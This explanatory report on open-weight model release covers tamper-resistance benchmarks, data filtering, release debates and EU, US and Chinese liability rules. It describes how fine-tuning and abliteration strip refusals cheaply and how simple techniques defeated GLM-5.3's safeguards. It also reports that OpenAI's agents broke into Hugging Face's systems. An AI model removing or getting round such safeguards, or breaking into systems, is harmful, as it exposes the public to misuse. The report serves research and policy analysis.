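The decision to release weights would be easier if developers could make refusals permanent. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, most of which change a model's safety training so that later training has less effect on its refusals. But Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of these defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while the best result in outside tests is several hundred.

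Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare models and defences under the same conditions. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. They used nine kinds of tampering, accidental and deliberate, and searched for the most effective settings for each. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer).

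For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. In a smaller set of trials, larger models were no safer. Under the same attack, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 and the 8B version reached 0.83.

One of the five defended models, trained with TAR, had a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama. But even before any tampering, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few developers would release a model that had lost this much accuracy.

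The researchers also applied seven defences to three models. None withstood full-strength attacks, but some helped against a much weaker attack. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut the score of the attacked Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, though it reduced the score much less on Llama 3 8B.

Defences that fail against a determined attacker may still prevent accidents. One of the defended Llama models averaged 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version. Such a defence would be useful to a company that only wants to change a model's tone.

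Casper and colleagues argue that enough training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them expensive. Removing them from a leading model costs about $1,200. Even a tenfold increase would deter hobbyists more than criminal groups, and it would not deter anyone who could download a version that someone else had already altered.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

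One way to keep a model from revealing dangerous information is to leave that information out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text filtered to remove material about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, far more than defences added after pretraining had withstood. Their unrelated abilities showed no decline.

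Casper and colleagues report that filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. It doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company filtered out harmful text and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a private model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well on biology, which may be because half of a source is still enough for a model to learn from.

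Filtering pretraining data seems to work best when it covers a whole scientific field. Casper and colleagues' review suggests that its protection is less durable against general tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, and against narrow scientific topics. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Filtering must also happen before pretraining, so it can't help with models already released.

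### Arguments for and against open release

One argument for releasing weights is that researchers can run experiments that would be impossible through an ordinary API, such as those that steered Llama and Qwen or read their activations. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open-weight model for themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the research organization Concordia AI, describes several practical benefits. A hospital can keep patient data on its own computers, and speakers of a less common language can adapt a model that its developer never tuned for them. New companies can compete without paying for pretraining.

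Vonk values open weights because nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model on his own machine. For the same reason, a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once its weights are released.

The economic benefits are harder to measure. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of what open-weight models contribute, so they had to rely on estimates for open-source software and open science.

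Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, a critic named Papadatos replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

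The strongest objection to releasing weights is that it can't be undone, whereas a developer who waits can still release them later. Flaws are also harder to fix after release. Tse and colleagues point out that a company hosting its own model can correct a flaw for every user at once, while an open-weight developer depends on people installing the new version. If many products use the same model, they share its flaws.

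Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that delaying public access to a model can help defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The head start lasted about five months, but restricting one model did not keep the ability out of public hands, because another company released a similar model.

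Much of the disagreement over release depends on how capable the model is. The benefits of release are easy to defend when the model would be of little use to an attacker. If it can build working attacks, the outcome depends on whether defenders can use it as quickly as attackers do.

### Staged release and capability thresholds

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers widen access in steps instead of simply choosing between open and closed, and publish the weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Tse and colleagues add that developers should take extra precautions at a lower capability level for open-weight models, because they can't rely on filters or bans after release.

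Z.ai tried a short version of this with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. It then released the model under the MIT licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). A month later, Anthropic reported that simple techniques defeated the safeguards.

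Two weeks may be enough to fix the most urgent flaws a model finds, but defenders had a much longer head start with Mythos Preview. A staged release also helps only until the weights are public.

Even with a strict threshold, a developer can miss a dangerous model if it tests only the released version, with its refusals intact. Thresholds also need to apply across companies. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release.

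### Who answers for a modified model

The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document the model and summarize its training data, among other duties. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law exempts many open-source models from some of the documentation duties, but not the most capable models.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

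Few people who fine-tune a model will come near this limit. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek R1 took about 5% as many GPU hours as training its base model, and removing a model's refusals can take far less. A person who strips the safeguards from a leading model would therefore usually not become its provider under the guidelines. The amount of computing is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, though it is easy to state as a rule.

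A company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while making it more playful would normally be below the limit too. It may still have separate duties under the AI Act for the product it builds with the model. Criminal law also applies to anyone who uses a modified model to commit a crime.

The original developer remains responsible for its own release. Developers can't easily monitor open-weight models afterwards, so, according to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

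In the United States, no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. In August 2026, the government introduced voluntary safety checks before release, which do not cover open models. The report also describes a start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say the rules focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights.

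Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people linked to the Chinese military allegedly used its models. GLM-5.3's MIT licence doesn't restrict how the model is used.

Casper and colleagues warn that as more people handle a model, it becomes harder to determine who is accountable for the harm it causes. For example, a Chinese company might train a model, an anonymous user elsewhere might remove its refusals, an American website might host the modified version, and someone in a fourth country might use it in an attack.
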